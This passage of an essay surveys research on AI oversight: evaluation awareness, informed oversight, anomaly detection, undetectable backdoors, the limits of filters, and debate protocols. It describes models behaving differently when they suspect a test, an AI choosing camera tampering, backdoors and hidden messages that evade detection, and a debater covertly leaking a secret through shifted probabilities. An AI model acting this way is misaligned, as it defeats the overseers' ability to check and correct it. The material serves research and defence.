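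A replay contains only situations that users have already brought to an earlier model, so it can't show how a new model would use capabilities that no earlier model had. Catching a rare failure may also take an impractical number of conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore still consider traditional tests essential for rare and severe risks, but models recognise these tests almost every time.

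Access to data is another limit. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations, so often only the company that built a model has the best evidence about it. Williams and colleagues found that replaying conversations from WildChat, a public collection, gave weaker but still informative forecasts.

### Training for consistent behaviour

If a system behaved the same whether or not it expected a test, its awareness would do no harm. Anthropic's document on how Claude should act includes the aim of "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". Claude is free to say that it suspects a test but should act as if the consequences could be real. Mythos 5.2's audit results suggest that Anthropic hasn't fully achieved this consistency, if the investigator has interpreted the internal signals correctly.

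Training for invariance has the same weakness as testing for it. A developer can reward a model for giving the same response with and without a sign of a test. This teaches the model to ignore the signs the developer thought to vary, but it may still react to others. In research on models that pursue whatever their grader rewards, OpenAI compares the problem to a medical program that learned to recognise the hospital where an X-ray was taken, rather than the disease. A model that has learned to please graders would respond consistently wherever it expects a grader to check for that.

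To measure invariance, an evaluator has to compare a model's behaviour when it expects a test with its behaviour when it doesn't. Telling the model it is in a test reliably produces the first kind of behaviour, but the second is harder to produce. The model may not believe an evaluator who says it is in real use, and suppressing an internal signal may change other things, as the emoticon feature shows. The remaining option is to observe real use, and Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has started to track the gap between evaluations and real use directly. This requires no assumption about what the model has recognised, but it provides evidence only after people have begun to use the model.

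## What can an overseer miss in a system's outputs or weights?

Watching a system in real use helps only if the overseer can recognise a bad output. Some outputs are bad because of how the system made them, which the output alone doesn't reveal. The overseer can then look inside the system, but some faults are also impossible to find in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does.

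### The informed oversight problem

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the informed oversight problem. An overseer trains a system by scoring its outputs, but the system may have information about an output that the overseer can't recover from the output itself. One of his examples was plagiarism. If an overseer asks for original drawings and the system copies an obscure one, the system has information about the source, but the overseer might have to search through every drawing ever published to find it.

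*Informed oversight*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, states the problem formally. Let U(y) be the true value of an output y, and B(y) the overseer's score for it. Training pushes the system towards outputs with a high B(y). This does no harm if the system can't predict where B(y) is higher or lower than U(y). But even an overseer more capable than the system may still make predictable errors, because the system may have used an idea in producing y that never occurred to the overseer.

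A system might solve a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions but hand in only some of the numbers. The answer is good if those numbers belong to a complete solution. An overseer that is better at Sudoku can find other solutions, but most of them have different numbers in those cells, so it has to complete this particular grid to check the answer. A computer can do that almost instantly for an ordinary 9×9 grid, but nobody knows a method that is fast for all very large grids. The system doesn't need to do this check, because it took its numbers from a complete solution.

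Here the overseer can ask for the full solution and check it. A comment on Arbital's entry points out that hidden messages are harder, because there may be a short proof that a picture contains one but no short proof that it doesn't. Plagiarism is similar, since the source proves that a drawing is a copy but nothing comparable proves that a drawing is original. The system that made the copy could easily reveal the source, but it would lose points by doing so.

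The earlier rule about average losses limits how strongly the overseer can discourage copying. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10, and the overseer can tell copies from original drawings of the same quality with an advantage of at most 0.05. The penalty for copying is then at most 0.5 points on average. If copying also lets the system submit drawings that look one point better, training will encourage it to copy.

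Christiano considered adding a bonus for informative explanations. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that this fails when a good explanation lowers the score the overseer gives. With a bonus of up to 3 points, a copied drawing might get 9 points without an explanation, but only 4 with an honest one (1 for the drawing plus the 3-point bonus).

Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* relies on rare, heavy penalties instead. The overseer needs a set of hints that always includes at least one that would expose the fault, such as a list of a million drawings the system might have copied. The overseer checks each output against a random hint, and sets the penalty high enough to make up for the small chance of finding the source. If copying gains one point, the penalty must exceed a million points. A system that made 10,000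 copies during training would have only a 1% chance of receiving it. The method therefore works only if the system understands the scoring rule without having experienced the penalty, and Saunders assumes it does.

### Training an answerer against a critic

An overseer could also train a system to imitate people who don't plagiarise. The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor analysed this idea in 2016, using a GAN that answers questions. One network, the answerer, generates humanlike answers. Another, the critic, receives a question and an answer and predicts whether the answer came from a person or the answerer.

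A critic that sees only the answers can miss the same faults as any other overseer. The answerer may plagiarise or hide messages where a person wouldn't, and the critic cannot penalise it for doing so.

If the critic can see the answerer's working, it can repeat the recorded computation, including its random choices, and check whether it leads to the answer. The critic will then recognise the machine almost every time, even if the answer is exactly what a person would have written. The answerer gets the same bad score whatever it does, so it can't learn from the score.

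Taylor wanted the critic to learn about the answerer's method without learning which random choices it had made. Her proposal adds two more systems, an adviser and a misinformer. Both know who wrote the answer, and both can see the answerer's internal state. The adviser tries to help the critic guess correctly and the misinformer tries to make it guess wrong, but the critic doesn't know which is which. If the answerer has plagiarised, the adviser can send a report that identifies the source. The critic can check the report for itself, so the misinformer can't do much about it. (Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, also relies on opposed arguments.)

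The weakness is that the adviser can also send the critic a complete record of the answerer's computation. To keep the critic uncertain, the misinformer must forge an equally plausible record for an answer that a person wrote. Suppose the question asks for a large number that is the product of two primes. The answerer picks two primes and multiplies them, and the adviser shows the primes to the critic. If a person supplied the number, the misinformer would have to factor it to forge a similar record, and nobody knows how to do that quickly. The critic can therefore recognize the answerer's number, even though the answerer has done nothing wrong.

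Training would push the answerer to avoid every computation that can't be reconstructed from its output. *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* discusses a similar restriction and raises the objection that it may avoid the hard cases. The objection seems right to me only if useful computations often can't be reconstructed from their outputs, and factoring suggests that this is so.

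### Two mechanisms behind the same prediction

An overseer with access to a model's internal computation might notice something unusual in it without understanding all of it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Christiano, has studied this possibility. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault and an AI model that is excellent at predicting what the vault's cameras will show. The model sometimes predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, and sometimes because somebody will tamper with the cameras. If tampering is easier than guarding the diamond, an overseer who chooses plans by their predicted pictures may choose plans that involve tampering.

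The two predictions presumably come about in different ways inside the model. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* asks whether an efficient test can always tell such mechanisms apart. Its hardest example is the Fermat test, a quick check of whether a number n is prime:

1. Pick a random whole number a between 1 and n − 1.
2. Divide aⁿ by n and find the remainder.
3. Pass n if the remainder is a.

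Every prime passes, and most other numbers soon fail. For example, 15 fails at a = 2, where the remainder is 8. But a few non-primes, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. A number without repeated prime factors always passes if p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. 561 meets it because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

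There are 78,498 primes below one million and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so someone who knew only the test might think that every number that passes it is prime. This assumption can fail completely when a search adds another condition. If the search is for numbers above 3 that always pass and are divisible by 3, the first result is 561, a Carmichael number, and no later result is prime either. In the analogy, primes are the cases where the diamond is really there, and Carmichael numbers are the cases where someone has tampered with the cameras.

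Better tests can distinguish primes from composite numbers such as 561. If n is an odd prime, 1 and n − 1 are the only numbers below n whose squares leave remainder 1 when divided by n. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves remainder 1, and dividing 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, so the square of 67 also leaves remainder 1. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 isn't prime.

ARC's post gives some reasons to hope that clearly different mechanisms can always be distinguished efficiently. Its author knew of no case where people lacked an efficient way to do so. It would also be odd for a hidden structure to affect a computation's result without being detectable. But the claim covers every possible computation, and the lack of known counterexamples is weak evidence while nobody can define "mechanism" precisely. A good test may also be much harder to find than the mechanism it is meant to detect. People knew the Fermat test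 for primes long before they found fast, reliable alternatives in the 1970s, and an AI model's training could likewise stop after finding a mechanism but before finding a good test for it. The author put the chance at about 20% that some precise version of the claim is true and would rule out sensor tampering.

If no efficient test exists, rewarding the model for honest answers about the diamond won't help, because training can't make the model do what no efficient computation can do. Studying the model's internals won't help either, because in a sense they don't contain the information about whether the diamond is there.

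One of ARC's fallback plans is to install so many sensors that deceiving them all would be harder than guarding the diamond, or at least couldn't happen by accident. More sensors would not help if all their readings end up in one database that an attacker can change. Another plan is to try to verify that the model understands its situation well enough to know when it is tampering.

A detector of unusual mechanisms would also raise false alarms. If a burglar's drill breaks, the diamond stays in the vault for an unusual reason, but nobody has tampered with anything.

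In a more recent overview of ARC's work, one of its researchers writes that nobody has turned the original hope into a well-defined conjecture, and that this line of research is mostly on hold. The researcher also explains why finished weights may be the wrong place to look. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what the program does. If someone obfuscated a model's weights this way, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore hopes to watch training and record new structures as they form.

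*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) notes that existing detectors usually look for unusual patterns in a model's activations, which attackers can learn to disguise. The paper's method instead uses estimates of how training examples influence an output.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets someone with a secret key control a model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. By planting a backdoor, the company could sell applicants a small change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, that guarantees approval. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on sample applications, but hardly any of them will contain such a change.

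Their first theorem concerns an observer who can only query the model. If secure digital signatures exist, every classifier has a backdoored version such that no efficient observer without the key can find even one input on which the two differ. Their second theorem shows that an efficient observer can fail to detect a backdoor even with all the weights and the training data, the highest of the four access levels. It covers only certain training methods, including one for networks with a single hidden layer, and assumes that particular mathematical problems are hard.

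Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended this to observers with unlimited computing power. Their theorem covers deep networks that take whole numbers as inputs. The first layer must be random and fixed, and must compress n numbers into m. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. For every honest method of training such networks, there is a dishonest one that produces almost the same distribution of networks. The total variation distance between the two distributions is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. If the first layer compresses a million numbers into 100, √(m/n) is 0.01.

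The dishonest trainer can change any input into a different one that gives almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find such a pair of inputs. An observer with unlimited computing power could find one by exhaustive search, but that wouldn't expose the trainer, because honestly trained networks contain such pairs too. The dishonest case differs almost entirely in what the trainer knows, so even a perfect examination of the weights reveals very little about whether the trainer was honest.

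Bogdanov and colleagues also found that an efficient attacker without the key to one of the 2022 backdoors can manipulate the model more effectively than the key holder can. A backdoor can therefore be undetectable without giving its owner any special power.

### Prompts and answers that pass every filter

Many companies use filters, separate programs that block harmful prompts before they reach a model or harmful answers before they reach a user. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that neither kind of filter can work for every model.

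Their main theorem assumes that there are time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers. Under this assumption, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. Such a filter that blocks at most 1% of the harmless prompts can block only slightly more than 1% of the harmful ones. When the model shares a secret key with the attacker, the result extends to all polynomial-time filters and assumes only that one-way functions exist.

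The theorem about answers also covers filters that run for longer than the model. For every model M, there is another model of similar speed, and a standard of harm under which its answers are harmful, but no efficient filter can tell those answers from M's. This comes close to proving that Christiano's problem can occur, where the maker of an answer knows what is wrong with it but a more powerful judge can't find out. However, the standard of harm in the theorem depends on the model, and neither the model nor the filter can consult that standard during use.

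| What the overseer examines | Overseers covered | Assumption | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier's answers to queries | Efficient | Secure digital signatures | A backdoored version of every classifier |
| Weights and training data | Efficient | Hardness of particular problems | Backdoored models for certain training methods |
| Weights of certain deep networks | Unlimited, with a small advantage allowed | None for undetectability | A dishonest version of every training method in the class |
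| Prompts | Much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles | Some model and some source of harmful prompts |
| Prompts and answers | Efficient, even if slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles | For every model, a harmful counterpart under some standard of harm |

### Repairing a fault without finding it

A defender might remove a backdoor even if nobody can detect it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands without checking for germs.

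The idea comes from older work on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 25, a user can pick a random number, say 60, and have the program compute 37 + 60, which is 97, and 25 − 60, which is 65 after adding 100. The program then adds 97 and 65, which gives 62. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this many times with new random numbers, the most common result is very probably correct, even though nobody has looked for the program's errors.

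A backdoor is harder to avoid because an attacker chooses where the errors are. If the quantity being predicted depends almost linearly on the input, the defender can pick two random points on a straight line through the input, chosen so that each point alone looks like an ordinary random input. A model that is accurate on most ordinary inputs will probably be right about both points, so the defender can extrapolate from its outputs there to predict the value at the original input. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the predictions.

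This makes errors larger. With 100 input features, the model must be within 1/2,000 of the linear rule on most ordinary inputs to keep the final error to at most 1. But the method needs no new training examples, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of features.

The repair method's security depends on the assumption that the true answers are close to a linear rule, a polynomial or a function from another suitable family, such as shallow decision trees. The model must also be accurate on average, but the defender can test that with random samples. If both conditions hold, the repaired predictions are nearly the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. A language model's answers follow no known rule of this kind, so the method can't yet clean language models.

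Further training fails to remove some backdoors, as Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022. Adding random noise to the inputs can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes those inputs. A buyer could also supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the trainer used them correctly. This would block backdoors that depend on dishonest random choices, but it adds a lot of computation and is difficult when the buyer relies on the trainer's expertise to design the training.

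Whether an overseer can defend against a backdoor also depends on the type of model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors whose trigger is an input chosen at random. If computing power is unlimited, defending against them is as hard as learning the function from examples. If it is limited, defence is easier than learning in some cases, but impossible for types of function rich enough to allow obfuscation.

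### Can intelligence be separated from judgment?

Ball and colleagues conclude from their theorems that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment, so filters outside a model can't make it safe. They direct this argument partly at a 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals and could check the actions of other systems. Ball and colleagues object that a weaker checker would miss some harmful prompts and that even a stronger one could miss harmful answers. They also see little reason to use the untrusted system if the checker is just as capable.

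They acknowledge that the models in their proofs are contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses often become real. In 2016, for example, a thief took more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had once seemed purely theoretical. This is a good reason to take the theorems seriously, but they show only that some models defeat every filter of a given kind. A filter may work well for the models that companies actually train, but an overseer can't rely on it alone, without separate evidence that the model isn't one that defeats it.

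The objection about equally capable checkers overlooks how much computation they need. A trusted system that needs 100 times as much computation may be impractical for everyday work but practical for inspections. If 500 prompts were harmful and it examined a random 1% of all prompts, it would have a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one harmful prompt. The main theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only filters much faster than the model. Extra computation can also help in theory. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proved under strong cryptographic assumptions that for some tasks, a defender who computes more after seeing the input can resist attacks that no fixed, published model can.

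The theorems also don't show that judgment inside a model would be any safer. The harmful model in the theorem about answers has all the relevant knowledge and does harm anyway. An overseer would still have to check whether a model's built-in judgment was good, and the backdoor theorems show that even full access to the weights may not be enough to do so.

An overseer can also try to repair a fault without detecting it, but this is a more limited response. The 2024 method can provably remove some undetectable faults, but only where the ground truth has a simple form. Ball and colleagues also studied filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. For some models, these filters fail if there are watermarks that survive every edit the filter is allowed to make. A filter allowed to make more extensive edits might succeed, but it could change what the user asked for.

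The claim about intelligence and judgment is therefore too strong. The theorems support only the narrower claim that an outside judge can't always make up for lacking the maker's computing time or private knowledge. Sometimes the maker can supply what is missing. For example, an overseer who can't solve a huge Sudoku can still check the system's solution.

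## How can a weak judge check a stronger system by questioning it?

A finished Sudoku grid proves that the puzzle has a solution, and anyone can check that proof by reading it. For some claims, nobody knows a proof short enough to read, but a weak verifier can still check them by asking questions that a prover can answer reliably only if the claim is true. Computer scientists have studied such exchanges, called interactive proofs, since 1985. A powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with the verifier, which then accepts or rejects the claim. An honest prover should be able to get a true claim accepted, and any prover should have only a small chance of getting a false one accepted.

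### Proving a difference that the verifier can't see

Suppose two networks each have 100 points and the same number of links. The prover claims that they are really different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier can't try every relabelling, because there are about 10¹⁵⁸ of them. It can do this instead:

1. Toss a coin in secret to choose one of the two networks.
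2. Relabel its points at random and show the result to the prover.
3. Ask the prover which network it came from, and compare the answer with the coin.

If the networks are different, a powerful prover can compare the shuffled network with both originals and always answer correctly. If they are the same up to relabelling, random relabellings of the two have exactly the same distribution (a total variation distance of 0), so even a prover with unlimited computing power is right only half the time. Its chance of giving 20 right answers in a row is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

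The exchange resembles the encryption game, except that here the verifier accepts only if the prover can tell the two sources apart. The verifier learns that the prover can see a difference, which would be impossible if the sources were identical, but does not learn to see it itself. The verifier must keep the coin toss secret, because a prover that could see it would pass every round even if the two networks were identical.

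Wrong answers prove much less, because the prover may be incompetent or unwilling to help. But the judge doesn't need this method to establish that two networks are the same, since the prover can write down the relabelling.

In 1992 Adi Shamir showed that a single prover with unlimited computing power can, by answering an efficient verifier's questions, convince it of the result of any computation that needs only a polynomial amount of memory (the class PSPACE), even if the computation takes exponentially many steps. However, Shamir's method needs an exact mathematical definition of the computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the theorem is false for computations that can consult a black box. Human judgement is a black box in this sense, because nobody can write down the rule people use to decide, for example,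 whether a clause in a contract is fair.

### Debate between two systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding a second prover. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which one wins. Each system tries to narrow the dispute to a point on which the other is wrong, until the remaining question is small enough for the judge to check.

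*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One system writes a large change to a program, and a second system objects that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge only has to look up which version the company runs, without understanding the rest of the program.

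The same narrowing works for long computations. Suppose Alice claims that a computation of about a trillion (2⁴⁰) steps ends with the answer "yes":

1. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through.
2. Bob says which half of the computation contains an error.
3. They repeat this with the half that Bob chose.
4. After 40 rounds a single step remains, and the judge checks it.

If the true answer is "no", at least one half contains an error whatever Alice says about the midpoint, so Bob can always choose a false half. If the true answer is "yes", Alice can state the true midpoints, and Bob's choices never lead to an error. Irving, Christiano and Amodei used this kind of argument to prove that debate lets an efficient judge decide every problem in PSPACE. Unlike Shamir's theorem, their result still holds when some steps are human judgements.

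The proof assumes that both debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power, since Bob may have to carry out the trillion steps himself to know which half is wrong. It also assumes that the judge never gets the last step wrong.

### How much the judge has to read

A judge's time is expensive, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits of a debate the judge must read. In their basic method, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob names one that she got wrong. If there are s operations, Bob's choice takes log₂ s bits. The judge reads it, then reads the result of that operation and its two inputs, so the total is

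log₂ s + 3

That is 23 bits for a million operations and 33 for a billion. The judge can't manage with many fewer. A judge that reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, has fewer than 2^ℓ places it could ever look. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must therefore read at least 20 bits.

For all problems that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The paper gives a figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit input, however hard the problem, but this leaves out a constant factor. If the judge's original procedure took n² operations, for example, the formula would give 43. The judge still reads very little, though Alice may have to write an enormous record, and the debaters again have unlimited computing power.

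### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Real AI systems have limited computing power, and in 2020 the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a fast primality test, so he knows that one of the ranges does contain a factor. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If he guesses, he is right about one time in ten, and Alice then divides the range he picked into ten smaller ones. After 300 rounds, the chance that he has picked the right range every time is about 10⁻³⁰⁰.

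Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Alice doesn't need to know the factors either. If the number were prime, an honest Alice could make the same argument, and Bob would fail in the same way. The judge couldn't tell the two debates apart, so a judge who rejected all such arguments would also reject correct ones.

In this example, Bob could avoid the problem by asking the judge to run the primality test. The problem is more serious when Bob has good reason to think an argument is flawed but has no such simple way to prove it. Obfuscated arguments also arose on their own in Barnes's experiments, so the problem isn't only theoretical.

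### Writing out every step

In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided obfuscation with doubly-efficient debate, in which one debater, Alice, has to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. The other debater, Bob, repeats the steps and points to one that is wrong, and the judge asks people about that step only. An honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

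People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so another version uses probabilities. At each step, Alice states the probability that people answer "yes", and the two debaters jointly choose a random number that decides the answer. Bob can challenge one of Alice's probabilities, and the judge then estimates it by asking people the question repeatedly. The number of repetitions depends on a constant K, which limits how much the final result can change when the individual judgements shift slightly. Using the numbers in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), K = 1 requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. A tighter proof might lower this, but a constant number of judgements can still be far too many.

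The method also lacks much of what made debate attractive. A system that writes software would have to document in detail how and why every part of the software works, even though the debate might have depended on a single library version.

### Probabilities that only have to convince the opponent

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, allows short arguments again but changes Bob's task. He no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

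1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If they imply a different probability for the question than he gave before, Alice gains points if she named the direction of the error correctly and loses points if she didn't.
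4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with it.
5. At the last level, a person judges the remaining subclaim, and the score depends on how far Bob's probability was from that judgement.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Later rounds count for more, so Bob can't profit by lying early and correcting himself later.

In the example with the 600-digit number, Bob can say that each of the ten ranges has a one in ten chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is, so she will usually pick a range that doesn't contain it. Bob's probability for that range is off by only 0.1, and by about 0.01 in the next round if Alice repeats the trick, so she gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

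Bob's probabilities can be wrong as long as they satisfy outcome indistinguishability, the standard from the medical board's audit, against small tests that use Alice's abilities. Someone who knew the factors would see the error at once, but in the debate only Alice chooses where to challenge the probabilities.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same kind of step-by-step corrections as in the audit to prove that suitable probabilities exist. Bob therefore needs only a limited multiple of Alice's computing power, however hard the question is. But that multiple includes a factor of q · 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. With q = 10, the factor is about 10 billion, so each argument can have only a few subclaims. The corrections also use the true answers, which nobody has during a real debate, so training would have to produce a good Bob in some other way.

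An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. To reverse the conclusion, a quarter of the supporting studies, or a sixth of all studies, would have to turn out not to support the drug. This argument has ρ = 4, however many studies there are. By contrast, an argument that fails if any one of its q subclaims is false has ρ = q.

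If Alice can find only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right. Mathematical proofs often have this problem because every step is essential, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving them to proof-checking software. Training also depends on stability, and needs on the order of ρᵈ debates of d rounds before it gets a useful signal, or 1,024 debates for ρ = 4 and five rounds. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original main theorem's definition of stability.

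### Objecting to a fragile argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either wins by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when in fact most of the 99 don't. At most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't, and checking one of those 66 at random exposes her with a probability of at least 1/4. If she says that 50 of the 99 support it, one wrong paper would reverse the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so he can object that her argument is too sensitive to a single error.

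Bob never has to know which subclaim is false. In a debate with three levels and ρ = 4, random choices catch a false claim with probability at least 1/64, and repeating the debate 293 times raises this to at least 99%. Checking every branch of an argument with 99 subclaims at each level would take 970,299 human judgements. The guarantee holds for every question, while prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average.

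Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. For any checker that asks m questions about an argument with d levels, each with sensitivity ρ, there is a false version of the argument that the checker can tell from the true one with an advantage of at most m/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, six questions give an advantage below 0.1.

### Checking one system without an opponent

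Debate needs an opponent that tells the truth and is as capable as the liar. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that this may be unrealistic and look for ways to question a single system instead. No such method can work for every computation that uses a black box, because if the result depends on thousands of judgements all being right, the verifier has to check all of them.

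They therefore assume that the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction of the judgements change. If a computation tolerates errors in 1% of its judgements, a prover can defend a false result only by getting more than 1% of them wrong. A verifier that checks 300 judgements at random will then find an error about 95% of the time. The assumption is reasonable for human judgement, since a conclusion that one careless answer can reverse isn't worth much. Chen and colleagues also have a method for black boxes with a simple algebraic structure, but human judgement has no such known structure.

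A dishonest prover may pass random checks by inventing each answer to suit the question. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this using the fact that an AI system is a program whose state the verifier can save. The prover first works out a complete record of the computation. Before each question, the verifier restores the prover to its state when it finished that record, so the answer can't depend on the other questions. The method fails if the system can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

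In an experiment, Guan and colleagues used a program that recognises handwritten digits in place of the human judge. The verifier needed a median of about 76 judgements, even for a computation that contained 67 million. It saved time only on computations with more than about seven million judgements, and at the largest size it took an eighth as long as the direct computation.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes another way to avoid needing an honest opponent. If people, laboratories or databases digitally sign their answers, a prover can't forge the answers it relies on. The verifier then needs neither an opponent nor a robust computation, but it has to trust whoever holds the signing key.

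### Honest debaters with other aims

Even if a debate always ends with the right verdict, a debater can choose among many honest ways of winning. Holland, Zhu and Xue study what a debater can do with this freedom. In doubly-efficient debate with varying human answers, the probabilities that one debater, Alice, reports only have to be accurate to within a small tolerance. She can reveal a secret unrelated to the question by reporting slightly high probabilities when the secret is "yes" and slightly low ones when it is "no".

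Holland and colleagues show that the information she can convey grows in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the shift, until she has conveyed the whole secret. Small shifts don't reduce her chance of winning. The researchers propose comparing her probabilities with human answers over many rounds, which can detect a persistent shift too small to notice in one round. This check requires more work from the judge and limits only this method. A debater could also influence the judge by choosing which true facts to mention and in what order.

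### When the judge makes mistakes

The theorems about debate mostly treat human judgement as the standard of truth. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, instead study a person who questions an AI system and sometimes gets a check wrong. Suppose each check would expose a false claim half the time, and the person gets 1% of checks wrong. A false claim then has at most a 0.51¹⁰ chance, or about 0.1%, of passing all ten checks, while a true claim has at least a 90% chance if the system answers adequately. If the person gets 20% of checks wrong, the guaranteed minimum for true claims falls to 11%.

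Smaller checks can help if people do them more reliably than one large check. But splitting an argument into steps can fail. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

The calculation also requires the error rates to hold whatever the prover does. In the game with the two networks, 20 rounds help because the prover can't predict the coin. But a judge's bias may be predictable. If people always trust longer answers, for example, a prover can give longer answers in every round, and adding rounds gives no protection.

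### Experiments with people and AI judges

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for a single answer and may be assigned the wrong one. In the first experiments, in 2022, short debates between people didn't help judges answer questions about a text they couldn't read in full. Michael and colleagues got better results in 2023 with skilled human debaters who could quote from the hidden text, and Khan and colleagues did so in 2024 with AI debaters. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites another finding from 2024, that stronger consultants made judges less accurate because judges agreed with them more often.

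Debate succeeded in these experiments partly because the debaters could give the judge quotations from a text that only they could see. Another study from 2024 found mixed results when judges had the same information as the debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated why in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of five pairs of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than with consultancy, mainly because it accepted fewer wrong answers.

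In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judges also checked the answers less often once a critic had given its opinion, which they treated as testimony instead of a claim to verify. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues regard this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

Two recent experiments tested people who began with false beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy lowered accuracy most, from 65.5% to 52.6%, among people with mainstream beliefs whose consultant disagreed with them.

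*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest and broadest experiment. The experiment used 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known topics in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three turns of up to 100 words. Across five versions of the experiment, 507 people took part, and about half of them started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. The table shows how often different judges chose the true statement.

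| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
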